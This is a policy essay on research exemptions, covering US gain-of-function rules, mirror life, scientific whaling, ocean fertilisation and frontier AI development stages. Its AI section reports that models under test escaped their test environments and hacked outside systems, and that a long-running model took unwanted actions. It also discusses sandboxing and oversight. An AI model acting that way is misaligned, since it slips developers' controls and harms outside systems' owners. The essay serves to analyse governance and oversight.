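NIH acted on the order before anyone had finished the new definition. Two days after Trump signed it, the agency stopped accepting proposals for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in July 2025 it suspended 40 existing projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) complained that the suspensions included research "long recognized as essential to public health".

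Opponents of gain-of-function research were just as unhappy with the list, which included almost no virus research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting the dangerous projects they oversaw. Ebright inferred this from what was missing, though the omissions are hard to explain if staff were applying the definition in good faith.

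The science office missed its deadline of 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts until the agency let him go in August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He had heard arguments about how much the public would see and whether officials could waive the ban on national security grounds. If he is right, a dispute over exemptions helped cause the delay, but he is a single, disappointed witness. Britschgi suggests the office was late because it was also writing the administration's AI policy, while Ebright suspected resistance inside NIH. The administration released the policy on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late.

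### What the 2026 policy bans

The text of the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) names seven outcomes. In simpler words, they are:

1. making a pathogen or toxin more harmful
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
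6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating a pathogen that is extinct or eradicated

Federal agencies may not fund dangerous research, defined as research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could also seriously damage society, for example by harming public health, farming or the economy. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called this the first explicit prohibition of such research.

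The second condition can decide whether drug research is banned. A laboratory developing a tuberculosis drug will usually want to know how the bacterium might become resistant to it, and that work could fall under the third outcome. The decision then depends on how much damage a resistant strain could do, and two competent reviewers might well disagree about that.

Doubtful cases fall into a category of "potential" dangerous research, which "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal belongs there. If it does, a committee at the university or company helps assess the risks and benefits and write a plan for reducing the risks. A single outside body serving the whole government then reviews the project, within 90 days if possible, and makes a recommendation to the agency. Agencies had to set up this body within 90 days of the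 policy and must name its members. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work was not dangerous.

Scientists whose research unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who do not can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. National security projects can get a faster review, within 30 days, but the policy contains no general waiver of the kind Nickels had heard officials discuss.

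The limits on foreign work cover more than dangerous experiments. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", a term that covers China. Before funding research in other countries, they must judge whether the foreign institution's safety rules match American standards.

A company that takes no federal money can still do all the research on the ban's list unless another law, such as the rules on possessing certain germs, forbids it. The government only "strongly encouraged" such companies to adopt similar controls, and admitted in a footnote that stopping all dangerous research would need a new statute. A university that receives federal money must report each year any dangerous work paid for by others, but the policy does not clearly require it to stop that work. The reporting duty still gives officials influence, because few universities can risk losing their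 federal grants. Bloomfield describes the 2025 order as an attempt to use NIH's $48 billion budget to change what scientists study "even on their own dime".

The ban also does not cover purely computational research, even if scientists use software to design new forms of a pathogen, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. It applies once a project includes plans to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that officials will form a group to monitor computational research instead.

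### How scientists and critics received it

The microbiologists objected the next day. ASM (2026) called the definitions broad and the difference between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous. The text supports the complaint. The outside body exists so that some "potential" projects can go ahead, but the official definition of a risk plan says it is not a plan for allowing dangerous or "potential" research. The drafters presumably meant that scientists must redesign the experiment until it fits neither category, but they should have said so. They also set two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another.

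Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the administration meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research altogether. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, had a good answer to the old criticism that funders in effect assessed their own work under the 2017 framework. He said an outside body would now do it.

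Ebright feared in 2025 that the administration would restrict only research in China and similar countries, but the final policy went much further. Whether it satisfies critics like him will depend on the agencies' guidance and on whether staff apply it to virology this time. The projects that NIH paused in 2025 will stay paused until the guidance and the review body are both in place, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb 2026).

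### Is the research worth the risk?

Scientists alter pathogens to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines and drugs, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains. Surveillance teams that know which changes help a bird virus infect people can look for them on farms and in markets. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the funding "undermines our primary defense". Gronvall argues that policymakers worry about laboratories while far more dangerous viruses evolve in what Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) calls "nature's gigantic lab".

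Another argument is based on scientific freedom. Researchers do experiments because they often cannot predict the results. A scientist who faces a five-year funding ban for misjudging a result may avoid the whole subject, and nobody will notice the loss of the treatments that scientist would have found.

The critics' test, set by Lipsitch and Galvani in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, is whether an experiment has a benefit "unachievable by safer means" that outweighs the risk. This test is hard for the most dangerous experiments to pass. Surveillance teams have looked for the changes that Fouchier and Kawaoka described, but it is difficult to name a vaccine or drug that depended on them.

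The accident risk is uncertain, but it could be large. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory works on such flu viruses. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a roughly 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting one. Fouchier replied that the precautions in his own laboratory made the risk many orders of magnitude smaller. The dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals has made people more worried about accidents without settling how likely they are.

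Critics also say that scientists can relabel their work too easily. The same experiment can be described as a study of how a virus changes hosts, a step towards a vaccine or an attempt to make the virus more dangerous, depending on who writes the grant application. Under the 2017 framework, a project that counted as vaccine development never reached the panel. Audits and an outside reviewer make relabelling harder and are probably the most useful part of the 2026 policy.

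The two sides are often talking about different experiments. Critics have a strong case against creating a new virus that could spread among people, but a weak one against studying drug resistance in tuberculosis. A narrower ban, with review of other experiments, would have met most of the serious arguments on both sides. The 2024 policy would have drawn a similar line between its two levels of review, although it banned nothing.

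### Why there is no treaty

No government has opened talks on a treaty against dangerous gain-of-function research. The Biological Weapons Convention's prohibitions depend on the purpose of the research, so they don't cover a risky experiment done for a peaceful purpose, such as developing a vaccine.

Governments have not explained the absence, but several reasons seem likely. A government that funds most of its country's risky research can stop it by withholding money, which is much quicker than negotiating. Few countries have a full domestic policy that they could propose to others. American officials kept replacing their own definition, so they could hardly have offered one to other countries. Inspectors would face the same trouble as in the biological weapons talks. The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, have spent years accusing each other over the origin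 of COVID-19.

Nobody got as far as a mandate to negotiate a treaty on gain-of-function research, so the dispute over research did not stall one as it did with cloning. The dispute did make the American rules weaker and later than they might have been, though changes of president did at least as much. A new administration dropped the 2024 policy one day before it would have taken effect.

Internationally, there is only guidance. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a voluntary framework with tools for reviewing research, overseeing funding and deciding what to publish. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* reports that Canada requires research institutions to have dual-use research policies approved by its public health agency, and that many German institutions have review committees although no law requires them. In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024) called the American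 system arguably the most rigorous in the world. In 2026 the American government said it wanted such research to stop everywhere, but its main instrument is money, which has little effect on laboratories funded by other governments.

### Mirror organisms

Scientists are now trying to set limits on mirror-life research before any mirror organism exists. Many molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life uses almost only one of them. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might not recognise a mirror bacterium, so it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Scientists might be able to make one in ten to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

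In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe. Some of the 38 had earlier worked towards mirror life, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for designing mirror cells. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* reports that all research with that aim has stopped, as far as its authors know.

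Agreement on mirror bacteria came much faster than it did on bird flu, largely because scientists had little to give up. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few foreseeable benefits of the bacteria. The main one would be cheap production of mirror molecules for drugs, and chemists may be able to make enough of those without any organism.

The dispute has moved to the steps that come before a mirror cell. Zhu (2025) points out that dozens of groups, including some at drug companies, have studied mirror proteins and mirror DNA for three decades, and hardly anyone wants to stop them. The difficult case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in cells. It would make mirror drugs easier to produce, but it would also supply one of the main missing parts of a mirror cell. Some scientists see it as a red line, according to WHO.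 Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that he would rather nobody built one but could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever took the next step.

John Evans and four colleagues proposed a middle way in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Researchers would agree on stages at which to stop and reconsider, without banning later stages in advance. That suits careful scientists, who will know more at each stage than they do now. A reply in the same publication, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, objected that the plan paid too little attention to people who want to do harm. Such people would not stop to reconsider, and they could use whatever the careful scientists had published by then. This is a good reason to draw the line before the ribosome, even if that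 hinders drug research somewhat.

By late 2026 the restrictions were mostly voluntary. UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium, and several American funders had refused to pay for work aimed at mirror life. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, which it treats as dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy does not mention mirror ribosomes, and a ribosome alone would probably not count as a harmful biological agent. No government had banned mirror-life research by law as of September, according to Huxiu, and some scientists thought a ban would be premature.

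An international group under the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing advice on where governments could set limits. Its four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. Policy researchers have also suggested banning mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments would not need a new treaty, but a laboratory that wanted to make drugs with mirror bacteria could claim a peaceful purpose. The parties would therefore first have to agree that no peaceful purpose justifies making mirror cells.

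## Who decides whether an activity is really research

How well a research exemption works depends on who can reject false claims to it. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each government judges its own defence work, so the American government itself decided that a model germ bomb it had built was legal. Governments have tried other arrangements for whaling and for experiments that add nutrients to the sea.

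### Whaling under permit

The 1946 whaling convention has a very generous research exemption. Article VIII lets a government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers it "thinks fit", according to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The convention's other rules do not apply to these catches. Since 1979 governments have had to show proposed permits to the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body that administers the convention. The committee can comment on a permit but cannot refuse it, and when its members disagree it usually avoids adopting even a majority view.

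The exemption mattered little while commercial whaling was legal. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted a moratorium on it, which took effect in 1986. Japan formally objected, which freed it from the moratorium, but withdrew the objection in 1986 under American pressure. It then began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA. The IWC's *Total catches* shows that Japanese ships killed 1,941 minke whales there in their last commercial season and 273 in the first research season, 1987–88.

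JARPA lasted 18 years and killed more than 6,700 minke whales, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014). The meat was sold in Japan, which was legal because Article VIII requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable. In November 2005 Japan started JARPA II, a larger programme with no end date, a year before the Scientific Committee finished reviewing JARPA. Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019) reports that nearly 18,000 whales had been caught under research permits since 1986, the vast majority by Japan.

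### The Court's test

Australia sued Japan in May 2010. Australia's expert witness, the mathematical biologist Marc Mangel, offered the Court criteria for a genuine research programme, including clear questions, suitable methods and peer review. The judges declined to adopt the criteria because these seemed to describe good research rather than the meaning of the treaty, and they did not write their own definition. *Whales, science, and scientific whaling in the International Court of Justice* (Mangel, 2016) counts about 40 international environmental agreements that mention scientific research without defining it, so a definition could have had effects well beyond whaling.

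The judges asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research at all and, if so, whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. To answer the second question, they examined whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They expected Japan to explain its choices, and looked at how it had set its sample sizes, how many whales it had actually caught, the timetable, the published results and cooperation with other scientists.

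Australia argued that aims such as keeping whalers employed would show that a programme was not for research. The judges replied that governments often have several goals and that the intentions of individual officials did not settle the matter. But the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could not kill extra whales to raise money. Leaving motive out makes a purpose test much easier to apply, since a judge can compare a plan with its own stated aims without working out what officials privately wanted.

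JARPA II passed the first part of the test. The judges accepted that it was broadly scientific and that researchers could get some of the data only from dead whales. It failed the second part because Japan had not justified the number of whales it planned to kill.

| Species | Planned catch per year | Actual catch, 2005–06 to 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 3,893, or about 430 a year |
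| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial with a lower target | 18 in total |
| Humpback | 50, after two years with none | None |

Japan said it needed more minke whales than before because it now wanted to model how minke, fin and humpback whales competed. Yet it caught few fin whales and no humpbacks, and never changed the plan. When it argued that it could study those two species without killing them, it weakened its case for killing hundreds of minkes for the same model. It had also based the minke target on a six-year study and the other targets on a twelve-year study, without explaining why. Mangel points out that a twelve-year study would have needed fewer minkes each year.

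Japan blamed the low minke catch on a ship fire and on sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The judges thought sabotage may have contributed, but the catch had already fallen, to 505 and 551, in the two seasons before the incidents Japan cited. After killing about 3,600 minkes, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither dealt with the programme's aims.

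On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Article VIII did not cover the permits, and ordered Japan to revoke them. Two of the judges had earlier chaired meetings in the UN cloning talks. Peter Tomka, by then the Court's president, voted with the majority, and Mohamed Bennouna dissented. The Court also found, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan to the Scientific Committee, so Japan had followed the rules for expert review even though the programme was unlawful.

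*The ICJ Whaling Case*, a critical law article, argues that the Court missed an opportunity by assessing the programme only against its own objectives. This left a real gap, because the judges said they would not assess the merit of a programme's aims. A government could therefore choose aims that require killing many whales and then design a consistent study around them. The test is better at catching a careless pretext than a careful one. But a stricter definition would also have been a problem, since Japan had never agreed to one.

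### What Japan did next

Japan cancelled JARPA II and caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15. The ruling did not cover Japan's research whaling in the North Pacific, where it killed 196 whales in 2014. Japan also designed a new Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A, to kill up to 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in the case* gives a remedy for each of the Court's criticisms, such as a fixed end date, a mid-term review and a study of non-lethal methods.

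An IWC expert panel concluded that the proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", according to Mongabay's *Expert panel rebukes Japan's new whaling proposal* (2015). RNZ (2015) reported that the panel asked Japan for two to three more years of preparatory work. Japan had already cut its planned catch after the judges found it too high. The Scientific Committee then found that the samples were probably too small to produce meaningful results, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Main items pointed out by the IWC’s Scientific Committee*. Japan promised further simulations and went ahead. Its ships killed 335 minkes in 2015–16 and about as many in each of the next three seasons.

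Japan also made another lawsuit harder to bring. ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) reports that in October 2015 Japan withdrew from the Court's compulsory jurisdiction any dispute over "research on, or conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea". Japan then left the convention. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan’s Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) said that members with different views on whaling could not coexist there. From 1 July 2019, Japan hunted whales commercially in its own waters and no longer killed them for research.

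Japan's catch then fell from 640 whales killed under research permits in 2018, counting the Antarctic season that ended in early 2019, to 307 killed commercially in 2020, none of them in the Antarctic. The hunt has continued since. In August 2026, the operator of Japan's whaling mother ship sent it to Fukuoka to encourage people there to eat whale meat, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026).

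The exemption clearly weakened the moratorium, but it may not have greatly increased the number of whales killed overall. Norway kept its objection to the moratorium, which allows it to hunt commercially. Without the exemption in Article VIII, Japan might have kept its objection too. Japan's research catches in the Antarctic never came close to the 1,941 minkes it took in its last commercial season there. The exemption probably also helped to keep Japan in the convention for three decades.

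### Adding nutrients to the sea

Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Some of the carbon sinks when the plankton die. In the 2000s companies planned to do this on a large scale and sell carbon credits. The governments that belong to the London Convention of 1972 and its 1996 Protocol, which regulate dumping at sea, decided in 2007 that too little was known to justify large operations, according to IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*. (The IMO is the UN's shipping agency, which hosts both treaties.)

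In October 2008, the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol on dumping at sea agreed that ocean fertilisation should be allowed only for "legitimate scientific research", according to IISD (2008), a research institute that follows environmental talks. The resolution is not legally binding, and it gives any company that wants to fertilise the sea an obvious reason to call its project research.

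The governments therefore adopted an assessment framework in October 2010. Officials first check whether a proposal is scientific by asking whether it would add to knowledge, whether the methods suit the question, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether anyone would profit directly from the experiment. They then assess the site, the likely effects on marine life and the plans for monitoring. The government responsible decides case by case and "with utmost caution", in the words of the resolution published by the IMO.

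Officials ask these questions before anything enters the water, and all governments are supposed to ask the same ones. But each government decides whether its own researchers' work counts as research. Experts advise on the decision, but the framework doesn't provide for review by an independent body.

Outside review can be quick. In January 2009 Germany's research ministry halted an Indian-German iron experiment in the South Atlantic for independent scientific review and let it resume about two weeks later. The researchers found that little of the carbon sank, which was useful to know before anyone sold carbon credits. Companies that ignore the process are harder to deal with. In July 2012 a company owned by a Haida village in Canada spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell credits. Most governments learned of it from the press three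 months later.

In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the rules binding. It would forbid ocean fertilisation without a permit, which a government could issue only for research that passes the assessment. The parties could later add other kinds of marine geoengineering. Australia, which was then suing Japan over whaling, co-sponsored the amendment.

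To enter into force, the amendment must be accepted by two-thirds of the protocol's more than 50 parties. By 2024 only six had accepted it: the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway, Estonia and Germany. About 30 more are needed, and even then the amendment would bind only the parties that accept it, according to the text published by the IMO. Until the amendment enters into force, the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply. The London Convention/London Protocol's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2024) contains a draft resolution in which delegates had not yet decided whether to say that these older resolutions "apply" or "remain relevant".

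A dispute over research probably did not cause this long stall, since governments had agreed on the exemption by 2010. Commercial interest in ocean fertilisation then faded for some years, so few parliaments had a reason to hurry.

### Three kinds of judge

| Who decides | Speed | Secrecy | Resistance to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | As fast as the government likes | Outsiders need not see anything | Weak |
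| An expert body beforehand | Weeks to months | Reviewers see the plan, if necessary in confidence | Good if they can refuse permission, poor if they can only advise |
| A court afterwards | Years | Much of the evidence becomes public | Strong, but only over states that accept its authority |

The whaling judgment came almost four years after Australia applied to the Court. Japanese ships killed another 791 minkes in the Antarctic during that time. The delay was tolerable because Japan was not threatening the species with extinction. But a court would be far too slow for research that could start an epidemic, since a virus could escape before the ruling.

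Expert review can also come late. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Expert Workshop to Review the Japanese JARPA II* (2015), the IWC's own scientists met to review JARPA II in February 2014. The programme had been running for eight years by then, and the Court ruled the following month. The reviewers' independence matters as much as their timing. Governments nominate most members of the IWC's Scientific Committee, which helps explain why it so often split. The 2026 American policy on dangerous pathogens provides more independence by sending doubtful projects to a body outside the agency that funds them, though that body can only make recommendations.

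The best arrangement is probably an expert body that can refuse permission, and a court to which other states can appeal. The experts would stop most bad projects before they began, and the court could deal with a government that ignored them. The Court's method of asking whether a project's scale fits its aims would also suit the experts, because they could use it without accusing anyone of lying.

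### When the research is secret

Experts cannot review a project they do not know about. Whaling fleets work in the open, and Japan reported its plans and catches, so the whaling case is little guide to how well expert review would work for a hidden laboratory.

Research that a government declares but keeps confidential is easier to handle. Reviewers can sign confidentiality agreements, which should satisfy most companies. But a defence ministry would probably accept only reviewers from its own country, and other governments would then have to trust them. That is better than letting a project's managers approve their own work, but it is still close to letting a country judge its own research.

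A treaty can address undeclared research by making registration a condition of the exemption, so that unregistered work is a violation whatever its purpose. A whistleblower or a foreign intelligence agency would then only have to show that the work existed. This rule would stop hidden laboratories from using legitimate research as an excuse, though it would not help find them. Governments with secret defence programmes would resist it, much as the United States rejected declarations and visits for biological research in 2001. Undeclared research is therefore a much harder problem where armed forces do the research than where companies do it and their own governments can make them register.

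## Where research ends and deployment begins in frontier AI

Companies do most frontier AI research, and their staff often use a new model at work well before customers can. A government that wanted to limit the most capable models but keep research legal would have to decide whether this internal use counts as research.

### From an idea to a product

A frontier model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Development starts with algorithm research, in which scientists look for better designs and training methods and test them on small models. Training the full model then takes a data centre weeks or months. First, in pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and computers adjust the weights to reduce its errors. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and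 computers adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

The developer tests what the trained model can do and how it behaves, and its employees start using the model for their own work. A limited release gives it to chosen customers, researchers or government agencies. A general release makes it available to anyone, usually as an online service. Some developers publish the model's weights, which they cannot take back.

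| Stage | What exists | Who can use it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm research | Methods and small trial models | Researchers | Ideas leak and help others to build dangerous models |
| Training | A model that grows more capable as training goes on | The training team | Theft; harmful actions if the model can reach real systems |
| Testing | Nearly all the abilities of the final model | Testers, sometimes from outside the company | Theft; actions that reach beyond the test |
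| Internal use | A working model, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers will get | Employees and automated agents | Misuse by insiders, damage to company systems, faster AI research |
| Limited release | The same model with safeguards for outside users | Chosen outsiders | Misuse or leaks by a few people |
| General release | The finished product | Anyone | Misuse on a large scale |

The stages of developing and deploying a frontier model overlap, since developers test it repeatedly during training and may keep training it after their staff start using it. But a model gains most of its abilities in training, so a limit on training restricts which models exist. Limiting release instead restricts who can use a model, because access expands most at that point.

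### The case for a limit at release

Most people who might misuse a model, such as fraudsters, can't do so while only its developer has access. A limit that applied before release would also prevent useful research. Testers can study a dangerous ability properly only when some model has it, and a company needs a working model to test its safeguards.

Release is also easy to see, which matters for verification. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on 30 September, before customers could use it, so foreign governments did not need inspectors to learn of it. It would have been harder for them to find out which model Google's engineers had been using that summer.

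Some companies already have a body that can stop a release, such as the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the company's restructuring. Delaying a product launch was probably easier for the committee than interrupting research would have been, because a launch has a date and somebody has to approve it.

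### What can go wrong before release

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying for the training, and the developer may not notice, because it still has its copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. LLaMA was too weak to do much harm, but a treaty exemption for research releases would have covered it.

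The developer can also misuse a model or lose control of it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in its safety framework. A limit on release would have kept Astra from the public, but not from a dishonest employee or a government that ordered the company to hand it over.

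A model can also cause harm without anyone misusing it. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods, whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, then used the failures to design new tests.

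The staff were using the model for real work, so they were also deploying it, and OpenAI itself calls this stage "internal deployment". Supporters of a broad research exemption could still fairly point out that internal use exposed the problem before the public encountered it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest argument against setting the limit at release is that a developer can use an unreleased model to build a better one. Much of AI research consists of writing software, so a model that writes software helps with it, whereas a nerve agent in a laboratory does not help chemists invent the next one.

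In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The company said it had not yet reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress because engineers can write much more of it without getting better models.

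Better measurements are hard to make. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced software developers about 19 per cent slower. By February 2026 it had evidence that newer tools sped developers up, but it no longer trusted the trial, partly because many developers did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026).

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has since compared two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the newer Fable 5. Each participant got one of the models at random and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with one easily scored task, so the gain on vaguer research problems could be much smaller.

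The most detailed outside study of a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

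That estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the 1.9 figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

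Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. The United States raised a similar objection to inspections of biological defence work in 2001. In both cases, the inspectors' evidence would itself have been valuable research. Still, METR had access that no other outsider had, and it was open about what it could not publish.

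Anthropic's reports show how hard it would be to enforce a limit on acceleration. The company's public risk report of August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less certain and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If a treaty had used such a threshold, governments could have argued for months about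 whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Google DeepMind was more cautious, reporting in October in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that it saw "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code but people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes.

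These findings are compatible because programming is only part of research. Researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. If programming takes up 30 per cent of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73 per cent of the original time, an overall speed-up of only about 1.4 times.

A month later, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He apparently meant AI that helps scientists build its successors, a much weaker claim than AI that builds them alone. The October report is probably the more careful source, since it was a formal risk assessment. But a company may also prefer to claim rapid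 acceleration in interviews while reporting none in safety documents.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) held a workshop for researchers on AI's growing role in research and found, in *When AI Builds AI*, that only some observers took it as a sign that full automation was coming. Continued acceleration looks more likely now than it did then, because METR has since found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

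Even a twofold speed-up weakens the case for relying on release alone. A company that could not sell its best model could still use it to develop the next one, and the gap between the company's models and those outsiders knew about would grow. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this gap already hides the trend. Someone looking only at public models could think that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

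A ban on release would slow research somewhat, because a company that cannot sell its models will eventually run short of money for training. The effect would be weak for a company with rich investors and weaker still for a government laboratory.

### Separate reviews for research, staff use and release

Some developers no longer treat release as the only point that needs a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, internal use and release. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) and trains its frontier models without live internet access. It reviews a model before staff may use it, tests whether it behaves as intended and then monitors it closely. The company reviews the model again before release, when it must also prepare for misuse by very large numbers of people.

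OpenAI wants some checks to come even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In August, Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements for safe development varied with the level of risk, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

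Company reviews at each stage of an AI system's development are a better template for a treaty than a single limit at release, because each review deals with the harm that becomes possible at that stage. Their weakness is that companies largely review themselves, as governments do under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The boundary between research and staff use would also be difficult to police. Suppose an engineer asks an unreleased model to rewrite part of the company's training software. She may be testing the model, using it as a tool or doing both, and the computer records would look much the same in each case. Asking what she intended would raise the same problem that inspectors face in biology. A numerical limit would be easier to apply, such as a cap on how many employees may use an unreviewed model or how much computing power they may use to run it. The cap on computing power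 would matter more, because a few researchers could get around a cap on employees by running thousands of automated agents.

### Can safety research be separated?

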